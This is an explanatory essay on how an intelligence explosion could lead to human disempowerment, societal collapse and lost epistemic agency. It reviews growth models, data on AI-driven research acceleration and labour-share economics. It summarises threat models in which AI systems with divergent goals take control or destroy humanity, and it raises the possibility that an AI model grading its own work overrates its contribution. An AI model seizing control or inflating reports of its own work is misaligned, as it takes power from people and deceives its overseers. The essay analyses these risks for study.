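# Societal collapse and the loss of human epistemic agency after an intelligence explosion

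## What the scenarios say and where they come from

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a growing share of the work of building their own successors. Some researchers expect this to lead to a sudden acceleration, with years of progress made within months. For decades, writers who took that prospect seriously worried mostly that the machines would kill everyone. Papers and essays from 2025 and 2026 describe other outcomes. In some, people stay alive but lose most of their influence over events. In others, people can no longer work out for themselves what is true, or the institutions that keep order and supply food, power and medicine collapse. These are different predictions, and an argument for one may not support the others.

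### The basic terms

An intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems add to the workforce that does AI research, and this larger workforce builds better AI systems, which add to it again. Other technologies have similar loops (better chips run the software that designs the next chips), but people still do much of the work in each round. During an intelligence explosion, a phone bought in January might seem as outdated by summer as a ten-year-old phone does today.

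Superintelligence means an AI system, or a collection of them, that far exceeds human ability in nearly every cognitive domain. A chess program on an ordinary phone can already beat the world champion. People don't find this alarming because the program can only play chess. A superintelligence would outperform humans by a similar margin in law, medicine, engineering and persuasion as well.

A major actor is a person, group or system whose choices significantly affect how a civilisation develops. A central bank is a major actor because millions of households pay more on their mortgages when it raises interest rates. Households as a group are also a major actor, though a single household is not, because banks, builders and governments all have to take their collective behaviour into account.

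Disempowerment is the loss of effective human influence over society, and it can happen while people stay alive and well fed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses a cup of coffee as an example. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because the customer can pay, and the customer can pay mainly because someone pays for their work. If machines do that work instead, the customer may still get coffee, perhaps with a generous state allowance, but will have lost their main source of bargaining power.

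Societal collapse is a rapid and lasting loss of the institutions that keep order and supply basic needs. An example would be a society where the power went out, the shops emptied, the police stopped coming, and years later nobody had managed to restore any of it. A week without electricity after a storm would not qualify, because the loss is temporary and most institutions keep working.

Epistemic agency is the capacity to form, check and revise one's own beliefs, and to act on them. For example, a patient exercises it when she reads about her diagnosis, asks a second doctor and then decides whether to have an operation. Philosophers disagree about whether epistemic agency exists.

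### Epistemic agency and true belief

Sceptics about epistemic agency start from the fact that nobody can believe at will. Even for a fortune, a person could not make themselves believe on a dry day that it is raining. Simion's *On Exercising Epistemic Agency* reports the sceptics' argument that agency is about making one's own decisions, and beliefs are not decisions, so beliefs are not exercises of agency.

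Olson (2015), in *A Case for Epistemic Agency*, grants that people cannot choose their beliefs, but locates their agency in the habits and methods they use to form them. In one example, Campbell wants to talk to whisky enthusiasts as an equal. Campbell reads tasting notes, learns the vocabulary and pays attention while drinking, and after a while can tell the age and region of a Scotch. Campbell never chose to believe that a particular glass came from a particular region. In another example, Jones thinks a university is conspiring against his daughter and reads her poor grades as proof. But he has also seen the library, the tutors and the counselling service, and knows from his own college days how hard the first year can be. Although he cannot drop the belief at will, he can make himself weigh all the evidence more impartially.

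Hilary Kornblith objects that people do not control the low-level mental processes that produce their beliefs. Olson agrees, but points out that people do control other processes, such as reflection, deliberation and attention. Similarly, a driver can steer a car without controlling combustion in the engine. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij objects that people cannot improve themselves as believers in some important ways. Olson does not accept that this rules out agency, but it does challenge the assumption that relying on AI must make people worse thinkers, because outside help could leave people better off if they are bad at correcting their own errors.

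Simion describes optimists who hold a much weaker notion of epistemic agency, which requires only the capacity to act for reasons. Almost anyone whose beliefs respond to evidence has it. An intelligence explosion could hardly take this kind of agency away, since even a person surrounded by forged evidence still responds to evidence. The warnings about lost judgment make sense only under a more demanding notion like Olson's, in which people can lose the skill of forming beliefs well or the means to use it.

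A person can be right without using good judgment, as when a lucky guess turns out to be true. The philosopher Keith Lehrer's case of Mr Truetemp, quoted in *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue*, is an example that doesn't depend on luck. A surgeon implants a tiny, very accurate thermometer in Truetemp's head without his knowledge, and the device makes him think of the correct temperature. His beliefs about the temperature are reliably true, but he did nothing to reach them and could not say why anyone should trust them. UC Davis' *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7* describe Ernest Sosa's distinction between "animal knowledge", which comes about more or less automatically, and "reflective knowledge", which involves a view of one's own reasons.

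A person who puts every question to an accurate AI system could end up much like Truetemp. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the phrase "epistemic passivity" for receiving finished answers that show no trace of doubt, conflict or evidence. But reliance alone cannot be the problem. Marchal, Chan and colleagues point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) that no one can master every subject, and everybody depends on scientists and journalists. The patient with the second opinion also trusts a doctor but, unlike Truetemp, can compare sources, look into their record and drop one that turns out to be bad.

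Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, also borrow a distinction from the philosophers Gunn and Lynch. In the narrow sense, epistemic agency concerns a person's own beliefs. In the broad sense, it includes changing what a community knows or accepts as evidence, as when a scientist persuades a field to demand larger trials. Marchal and colleagues apply the broad sense to AI systems too, because these systems can reshape shared knowledge whether or not they have beliefs. People could therefore keep control of their private thinking and still lose most of their influence over what society treats as true.

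### From Good's machine to the writing of 2025 and 2026

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the idea of an intelligence explosion in the 1960s. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good imagined starting with a machine that had no more potential than a small lizard. With a far bigger budget, people could build one with the potential of a human baby, and with a little more money, one with the potential of the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, and "human scientists might have to take a back seat". Good guessed that all this would happen by 1978. The essay also mentions overpopulation caused by the end of disease and unemployment caused by robots, and Good expected the machines to suggest remedies. The idea that people might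 stop being major actors is therefore as old as the idea of the explosion, though it did not bother Good very much.

The famous version came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. It would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Readers often remember this proviso but forget that the paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

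The argument shows that a better machine would follow, but not how much better or how soon. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, the improvements could slow and gradually stop. In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) still called the intelligence explosion theoretical and without empirical support. Chan and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the productivity gains from automating AI research had not yet reached the level needed to start one, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

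Extinction became the main theme later. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) traces that warning to a 1983 essay by Vernor Vinge, who thought the world would pass beyond human understanding. In the most discussed scenario, as summarised by the research group AI Impacts, developers create AI systems that have goals and are better than people at many valuable tasks, including strategy. The systems use this advantage to take control of the future, either by accumulating social and economic power or by carrying out a plan to destroy humanity. Because their goals differ from people's, they bring about a future that people would not have chosen. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the modern vocabulary for this worry, and in 2025 the forecast *AI 2027* and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* updated it.

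In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reject the "all or nothing" view, on which people either fail to make AI systems share human aims and lose everything, or succeed and let AI solve the remaining problems. They expect a century of technological progress in under a decade, bringing many separate problems: new weapons, seizure of power by whoever controls superintelligence, the legal status of digital beings, and epistemic disruption, meaning serious but manageable damage to how people and institutions reason and decide. The essay *Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse* replies that "disruption" is too mild a word. Also in 2025, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence through many small decisions to replace them, without any AI system seizing power.

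*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises a 2025 scenario in which Atoosa Kasirzadeh expects moderate harms to accumulate: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, lost trust, economic instability and rights violations. Together they weaken a society's ability to absorb shocks until it collapses permanently. Jedlička's own proposal is that the mere expectation of superintelligence could cause an upheaval before it exists.

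### Four outcomes

Jedlička classes both Kasirzadeh's scenario and that of Kulveit and colleagues as gradual. Both are slow, but they end differently, and the endings matter more for judging the evidence.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction, civilisational collapse and permanent disempowerment. Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count. Civilisational collapse is a large and persistent decline in the capacities that sustain global civilisation, whether or not survivors can rebuild. Permanent disempowerment means that people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way of regaining it, though they may live in great comfort. The definitions treat survival, civilisational capacity and agency as separate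 questions, so if people survive, there are four possible outcomes: collapse, permanent disempowerment, both or neither.

| | People keep their influence | People lose their influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Social order holds** | People and institutions adapt, under great time pressure. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to prepare for this. | A rich and orderly society that people no longer steer. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. |
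| **Social order breaks down** | Institutions fail, and people run whatever is left. Kasirzadeh's scenario fits here, as does the unrest that Jedlička describes. | AI systems hold the power and human institutions are gone. Extinction could follow. |

Some scenarios are hard to place in the table. Kulveit and colleagues also describe an absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs inside an economy that looks wealthy, because machines outbid them for land and energy. The machine economy works well, and only the part that served people has failed. This scenario belongs in the bottom right under the definition of collapse above.

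A stable society can exclude most people from political power. For much of history most adults had no vote, in states that lasted for centuries. Those states still needed their subjects as workers and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues stress that systems that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed because they ran on human effort. An economy that ran on machine effort would lack that weakness. An argument for disempowerment is therefore partly an argument against collapse, since the society it describes could neglect people and carry on. A society can also collapse while people remain in control. When a central government falls, militias, mayors and clan elders take over what they can, and human choices still determine what happens, though life may be terrible.

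Evidence for one cell is therefore not evidence for another. If wages shrank to a small part of national income, that would support the top right cell but tell us very little about whether the power grid was about to fail. A general strike that stopped a country would suggest that order was fragile and prove that people still mattered.

The same separation affects any attempt to put a number on the danger. Sienicki and Sienicki split the probability into two parts:

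P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

E is any of three permanent outcomes (extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment), and C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI helps cause. E can happen without C if humans lose their influence peacefully and permanently. Anyone who calculates the chance of E only by multiplying the chance of C by the chance of never recovering from it is assuming that E cannot happen without C.

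### The causal chain

The scenarios can also be read as stages of a single process, and the fear of a general breakdown after an intelligence explosion depends on that reading. No step is automatic, so each needs its own argument. Vinding, in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, notes that AI could come to dominate without developing fast. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, people could lose their influence without a sudden jump in AI's abilities. The upheaval Jedlička describes could begin before AI dominated or people lost their influence.

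The chain of events starts with fast AI progress, which produces systems that do most work and make most decisions better and more cheaply than people can. Companies and governments hand tasks over to these systems, and human influence shrinks. As people make fewer decisions and take more on trust from systems they cannot understand, they lose the practice and the means of judging for themselves. Social order finally breaks down because the public cannot tell what is happening to its institutions and so cannot repair them when they fail.

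## How fast AI could improve, and how fast society would have to change

Every later step in the chain depends on AI improving much faster than it does today. AI systems could speed up this improvement by doing research on hardware as well as software, but Chan and colleagues focus only on software because that feedback loop is faster. A factory for better chips takes years to build, while a company can use a better model for its own research almost as soon as the model exists.

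Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. The estimate divides the roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that OpenAI can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that an AI system produces while working on an eight-hour research task. Allowing for error, they put the number between 2 million and 200 million.

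### How much of the work AI already does

AI systems wrote a few percent of the approved code at Anthropic in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. But code is only one part of research, so in September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, with a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. An AI "leads" work when it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The company's model Claude led about 26% of the research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

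The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from a month of work records and internal messages. Claude studied how staff had done each task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the level of automation. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the 26% figure is too high.

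OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. Before June, they had worked fewer hours than the staff. OpenAI believes it now has an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and the agents did very little high-level planning.

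None of these figures measures progress itself, since an agent can work all night on a bad idea. Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, but that does not make them eight times as productive. Thomas Kwa of the evaluation group METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase implies that coding agents alone have made each researcher more than twice as productive. Faster researchers don't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because they still need computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress.

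The controlled experiments that should settle this question have become hard to run. In February, METR (2026) called the data from its latest study of software developers unreliable, largely because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Those who refused are probably the ones who gain most from AI, so the study likely understates how much AI helps.

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on a general capability index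 were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the speed-up, and saw no obvious bottleneck for the coming year.

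Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. There is also some tension with the company's public statement in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document.

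Doubling the pace of progress is a real acceleration, but it falls far short of years of progress in months. An intelligence explosion also requires each speed-up to help cause the next, and a doubling alone doesn't prove that this is happening. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of about 90% to April 2024, when AI systems did far less of the research, and connects it with the rise of reasoning models and new training methods.

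### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Chan and colleagues model this with an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, E is the effective amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the rate at which quality improves. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software gets better.

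Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more labour, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ

The growth rate rises as A rises if λ is larger than β. The returns to research effort, r, are defined as λ/β, so this condition is equivalent to r > 1.

Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), which shortens or lengthens the next doubling. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. If β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, the timetable for all ten depends on λ as follows.

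| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 20 years |

The tenth doubling takes 16 days if r = 1.5 and three and a half years if r = 0.8. With r = 0.8, progress never stops, but it soon becomes slower than people are used to.

Much therefore depends on r. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated it from the history of three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% credible intervals, which Chan and colleagues list in a note, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, at which the loop would fade.

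Chan and colleagues average the estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. At that point, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take five weeks.

The value of λ here is surprisingly high. It implies that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, whereas the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes λ to be at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's effort. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, r falls just below 1 and there is no acceleration. That probably understates the acceleration, since refitting the data with a lower λ would also change β. But even if r keeps its value, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17 when λ is 1.

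Chan and colleagues point out other problems with the data. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published authors as a proxy for research labour. Computing power also grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimates of r too high. In the other direction, the estimates mostly leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run. They also treat a more capable system as equivalent to more researchers, although many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace a brilliant one.

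### Computing power, human tasks and waiting

The value of r already includes diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues name three other frictions that could stop an explosion even if r is above 1: limited computing power and data, tasks that AI can't do, and processes that take time however clever the researcher is.

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Whether a shortage of it would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists describe with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, a lab can make up for scarce computing power with more thought, perhaps by designing smaller and better experiments. If σ is below 1, the extra researchers end up waiting for computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that when σ is above 1, the condition for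 an explosion is the same as r > 1. When σ is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, and in that case human researchers alone could cause one. They find this fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, at which an explosion is possible. But useful experiments may have to be nearly as large as the best models of the time, which kept growing. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing power, σ was −0.10. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that thought can't replace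 experiments at all.

Both results come from the same 27 observations. For lack of data, both also assume that the computing power used for research was always a third of the amount used for training, a figure based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. It would be unwise to rely heavily on either number. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments to large models, and AI might get better at this.

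A small piece of more recent evidence comes from OpenAI, which restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026 for security reasons. The computing power assigned to models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but researchers made up about 85% of the drop by moving other projects onto the freed machines. They seem to have had plenty of experiments waiting, as one would expect if computing power is scarce.

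The second friction is work that only people can do. If AI does 90% of a project instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their old speed, the project goes only ten times faster, and making the AI cheaper won't help. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore distinguishes getting more AI work out of each unit of computing power from shrinking the share of tasks that only humans can do. An explosion limited by human tasks needs the second kind of progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a shortage of human labour weakens the loop if AI can help with only some parts of research.

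Davidson and colleagues, whose work Chan and colleagues cite, calculate that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could produce explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. Nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the research group tried six models on its own real work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The models included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the best then available.

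Ord examines waiting more closely than any other friction. A training run can last three months or more. The equations above treat progress as continuous, but AI systems arrive one after another. Ord calls the time it takes to go round the loop once the "generation time". In a continuous model with r above 1, software quality reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord proves that in a model with separate steps, this can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

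In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example of how that would work. Suppose AI researchers need two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. At double speed, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. After four years, they have completed infinitely many doublings. The example fails if part of each round has a minimum duration, such as a week, and Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. A developer can rewrite the software around a model in seconds and redesign its training in months, but developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The faster improvements change too little of the system to continue without the slower ones.

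Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI replaces human researchers, settle into a fast but steady exponential, and finally level off. Ord's argument rules out infinite growth but still allows an intelligence explosion. If each round of improvement took a month and doubled software quality, the software would be about 4,000 times better after a year.

### Thorstad's objections

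In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the idea of an intelligence explosion assumes a kind of growth that needs extraordinary evidence, which its defenders haven't supplied. Thorstad points out that good ideas get harder to find, that one bottleneck can hold up an entire process, and that physical limits eventually stop any growth. Exponential increases in computing power, Thorstad adds, have often brought only linear improvements in performance, for example in chess.

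The chess argument is the weakest of these. Ord notes that chess ratings are logarithmic, so adding a fixed number of points multiplies the odds of winning. The same progress therefore looks linear in ratings but exponential in odds. This also undermines claims that AI progress is exponential when they rely on a conveniently chosen scale. Physical limits are real but may be far off. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a rough measure by which language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people do.

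β already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The question is whether research labour can grow fast enough to compensate. In other industries it couldn't, partly because training people is slow. The number of US researchers took seventy years to grow a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues think an automated workforce could grow that much in months or years, so the record of those industries may be a poor guide.

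Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because Whitfill and Wu's data can support either side. His demand for strong evidence is also still partly justified. METR's findings show that AI is probably speeding up AI research, which no one could show in 2024, but they don't show that r is above 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves put the chance of an accelerating software loop at about 50%.

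### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse's prediction of a century of technological progress in under a decade depends on the total amount of research done by people and AI systems, and doesn't require an accelerating loop. In early 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the hardware available to run models was growing 2.5-fold. Together, these trends multiply AI labour by 25 each year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. The growth in AI labour makes little difference to the total while AI does a small part of the world's research, but once AI does as much as people do, the total starts to grow at something like the AI rate.

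They calculate that making a century's progress in ten years would take a 600-fold increase in research effort over the decade, or nearly a doubling every year. The figure allows for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find. They later round it up to 1,000, then raise it to 10,000 because research also needs laboratories, equipment and physical experiments.

The other side of the calculation is how much labour AI could supply. In their conservative case, training runs have stopped growing, there is no software feedback loop, and AI research effort grows only fivefold a year. Research effort would still increase ten-million-fold in a decade, a thousand times more than the stricter requirement. In their aggressive case, it would grow 25-fold a year, a hundred-trillion-fold increase over the decade.

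With such a wide margin, moderate errors in the growth rates hardly matter, but the assumptions about what AI labour can do matter much more. AI first has to match human researchers across nearly all the thinking that research involves, and Epoch AI's test suggests that in November 2026 it didn't yet do so even for one small organisation. The extra factor of ten for physical work is also little more than a guess. Some fields may be unable to advance without more laboratories, however much thinking AI does, as in the pessimistic version of Whitfill and Wu's model.

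MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance quickly while particle physics made no progress. They also expect AI to design much better experiments and get more out of existing data. This is reasonable, but people could then see a hundred years of progress in software and perhaps ten in their local hospital. A century of progress averaged in this way could be very different from the last century, which brought penicillin, jet aircraft and national power grids as well as new theories.

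### Why society would not keep the same pace

To show what such a decade might feel like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. In their scenario, the atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum during the Cuban missile crisis.

Technology would develop faster while people still thought, talked and learned at the usual speed, so the effect would differ from all of history running faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining that technology developed at its historical rate while everyone was awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

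Physical constraints would also slow many technologies. An AI system might design a better heat pump in an afternoon, but someone would still have to build the factory and fit a pump in each house. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI systems might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval all take time. Such delays would be frustrating for an invention like a cancer drug, but they would also give people time to adjust before new technologies began to replace their jobs.

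Software has fewer of these delays. A company could replace its customer service department with an AI system within weeks, while the former staff might need years to retrain and a parliament might need a year to pass a law about it. The strain on society would therefore be greatest where a change can spread as software but the response depends on people. For much the same reason, Chan and colleagues worry that threats could outpace defences and that checks on power could erode.

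Institutions often have fixed timetables. At ten times the normal pace, forty years of technological change would fit between one American presidential election and the next. AI advisers could help officials read and draft faster, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human brains and institutional schedules to remain a bottleneck. Governments and companies that wanted to keep up would then have a reason to let AI systems make more of the decisions themselves.

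## How competition could leave people with little influence

Each of those decisions could be sensible on its own. A bank that lets an AI system approve loans in seconds will take customers from a rival that makes them wait for a loan officer, and the rival will soon use one too. Many such decisions together result in gradual disempowerment, and an intelligence explosion would leave people less time to notice it and respond.

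Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, for two reasons. People deliberately steer these systems by voting, shopping, suing or going on strike. The systems also depend on people to run: a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, a company needs staff, and a song needs people to sing it and pass it on. The importance of this dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

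If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, institutions will no longer depend on people to do them. People will also be less able to steer institutions deliberately, since a strike is no threat if nobody needs the strikers' work. Some systems already reward things that are bad for people, such as apps that earn more the longer they keep their users awake, and AI would make these systems more effective. When people lose influence in one domain, they then lose it in others. This could happen without any hostile AI, even if every system did exactly what its owner asked and every owner did only what competition made necessary. The argument is therefore weaker where there is little competition. A court, for example, can keep its human judges for as long as the law requires them.

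### Pay could hold up while labour's share disappears

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers earn 60 and the owners of capital earn 40. AI then raises output to 10,000 units, but workers still earn 60 and the owners of capital get the other 9,940. Labour's share of income has fallen from 60% to 0.6%. Even if wages had tripled, labour's share would be only 1.8%.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) derives a similar result by assuming that developers create artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to turn computing power into any kind of useful work, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. Some work, such as producing food and energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Restrepo calls this "bottleneck" work and concludes that machines will eventually do all of it, because a fixed number of people would otherwise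 hold back the rest of the economy. People could keep doing other work, perhaps including crafts, hospitality and academic economics, because growth doesn't depend on it.

In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output is then

Y = A × (Q + H)

Workers earn what the computing power they save would produce. If Q is the economy's computing power and H is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, labour's share of income is H/(Q + H). That share falls toward zero because Q keeps growing and H doesn't.

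On this measure, people are still far ahead. Restrepo estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ calculations per second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would therefore have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of the computers. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse gave for the hardware that runs AI models, computers would catch up in roughly 12 to 17 years.

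To argue that total wages would not fall, Restrepo imagines a small but representative group of workers moving to a zone without AGI and working as people did before. They would produce as much as they used to. If the AGI economy had been paying them less than that, their move would raise total output, which is impossible if competitive markets were already maximizing output. Total wages must therefore be at least as high as before. The proof covers only the total, and Restrepo expects sudden losses for some workers if AI learns new tasks in jumps. The proof also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If workers in the zone needed land or energy, they would have to outbid the AGI economy for them.

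Wages do collapse in the main AGI simulations in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). Machines take over all tasks within 20 years in one simulation and within five in another, and output eventually grows by 18% a year. With the numbers they use, the wage falls from about 1.4 units to 0.5. Their model differs from Restrepo's mainly in its starting point. Korinek and Suh's workers begin with plenty of machines that need human operators, which makes labour scarce and keeps pay high until automation is complete. Restrepo's economy begins with no useful computing power, so its workers have no such advantage to lose. Today's workers do have machines, so Restrepo's reassuring result is less relevant to them.

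Korinek and Suh also study a world in which some tasks always remain for people. Wages then depend on a race between automation, which takes tasks away from workers, and investment in new machines, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Using the same numbers, they find three possible outcomes.

| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
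| Below 9% | Grow twice as fast as automation | Settles above zero |
| 9% to 18% | Keep growing, but more slowly than output | Falls to zero |
| Above 18% | Collapse, then stagnate | Falls to zero |

In the middle range, wages rise forever while labour's share of output falls towards zero. (Korinek and Suh state in their proposition that the share goes to one in this range, which seems to be a slip, since wages there grow more slowly than output.) In two other results, wages fall even though people still have tasks to do. If growth needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall. If AI automates many tasks at once but a long tail of harder tasks remains, wages collapse and start to recover after about nine years.

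The strongest argument for expecting a high labour share is that people value some things because other people make them. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) gives an example in which machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human-made ones at most one. Labour's share in the example still rises towards 100% as machines multiply, because people who already have plenty of cars, clothes and food would rather have a concert ticket than more of the same.

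Forethought nevertheless expects the share to fall. Other things will stay scarce too, including natural beaches and historical artefacts. Armies could use almost any amount of machine output, because each side needs more than its enemy has. Time is also limited, so someone who spends an evening at a human concert misses machine-made entertainment that may be far more absorbing. Wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation are now less than 0.6% of national output.

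### What the labour market shows so far

American workers received 52.7% of the output of businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a broader measure, by which 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income. Over the past year, real hourly pay rose 0.7% while output per hour rose 2.4%, so pay is growing as workers' share shrinks, as in the middle row of the table.

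But most of the decline came too early for AI to have caused it. The share was 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's Barr dates the start of the fall to 2001. Economists disagree about the causes, and *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (International Business Times, 2026) lists weaker bargaining power, automation and changes in how businesses record their income. The economist Gregory Daco, quoted in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), thinks even the recent gains in productivity predate AI.

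The latest figures may be different. The share fell by one percentage point in six months, to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, compared with an average fall of less than 0.2 points a year since 1960. If it kept falling that fast for several years, the decline would be hard to explain by the old causes alone. Two quarters are too few to tell, because the figures fluctuate and statisticians often revise them.

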